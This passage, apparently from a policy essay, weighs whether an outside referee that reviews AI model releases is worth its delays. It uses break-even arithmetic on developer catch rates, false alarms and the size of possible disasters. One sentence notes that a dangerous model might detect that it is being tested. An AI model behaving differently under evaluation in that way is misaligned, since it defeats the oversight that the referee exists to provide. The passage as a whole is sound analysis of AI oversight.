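The first three rows show that the case for a referee depends on how badly developers judge. The break-even value is about seven times as high for developers that catch nearly everything as for developers that catch nothing. No single row fits the evidence on AI developers. Their own checks may work well when a fault would annoy customers, as OpenAI's seem to have done with GPT-6.1 Astra. The checks have been much worse when the harm falls on strangers, as in the hacking tests, and a referee would add more in those cases.

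How much the referee adds also depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the developers. In the second row, it catches 80% of the dangers the developers missed. But the developers will have stopped the dangers that are easiest to see. If the four dangers the referee can recognise include all of the 2.5 that the developers would have stopped anyway, it prevents only 1.5 more disasters, and the break-even value rises from 5.75 to 7.3. The result would be the same if developers stopped checking because they expected the referee to do it.

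Waiting time can matter more than any of this. METR's study of Anthropic, which was not a review of a release, took eleven weeks. If every release had to wait that long, the fifth row would be closer to the truth than the second. A referee that did most of its work during training could avoid much of this delay.

To use these numbers, one needs to know how bad the disaster would be. Suppose a delay costs $20 million, so that one unit is $20 million. A break-in that costs $60 million to clean up is then three units, and the referee isn't worth having even if developers stop none of the dangerous releases. An accident that costs $200 million is ten units, and the referee is worth having if developers stop half of the dangerous releases but not if they stop nine in ten. A catastrophe that costs $1 trillion is 50,000 units, far above every figure in the table, so a referee like this would be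 worth having even if developers judged very well. Whether developers are too optimistic therefore matters most for accidents of middling size.

That conclusion depends on the 80% figure, which is invented. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models a referee would catch. The share is probably lowest for models that could cause catastrophes, because there are no past cases to learn from and such a model might also detect that it is being tested. False assurance would reduce the referee's value further. The referee in the example lets through one dangerous release in five, so if people trusted its approval so much that each remaining disaster did five times the damage, it would cause delays without reducing the total harm.

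By the same arithmetic, what a referee should try to improve depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose developers stop half of the dangerous releases, and the referee can either halve its false alarms or catch every danger that reaches it. Halving the false alarms saves 4.75 units. Catching every danger prevents another half a disaster but adds half a delay, so it is the better choice only if a disaster counts for more than 10.5 units. A referee for ordinary faults should therefore focus on clearing safe models quickly, and a referee for catastrophes should focus on finding the dangers it misses.
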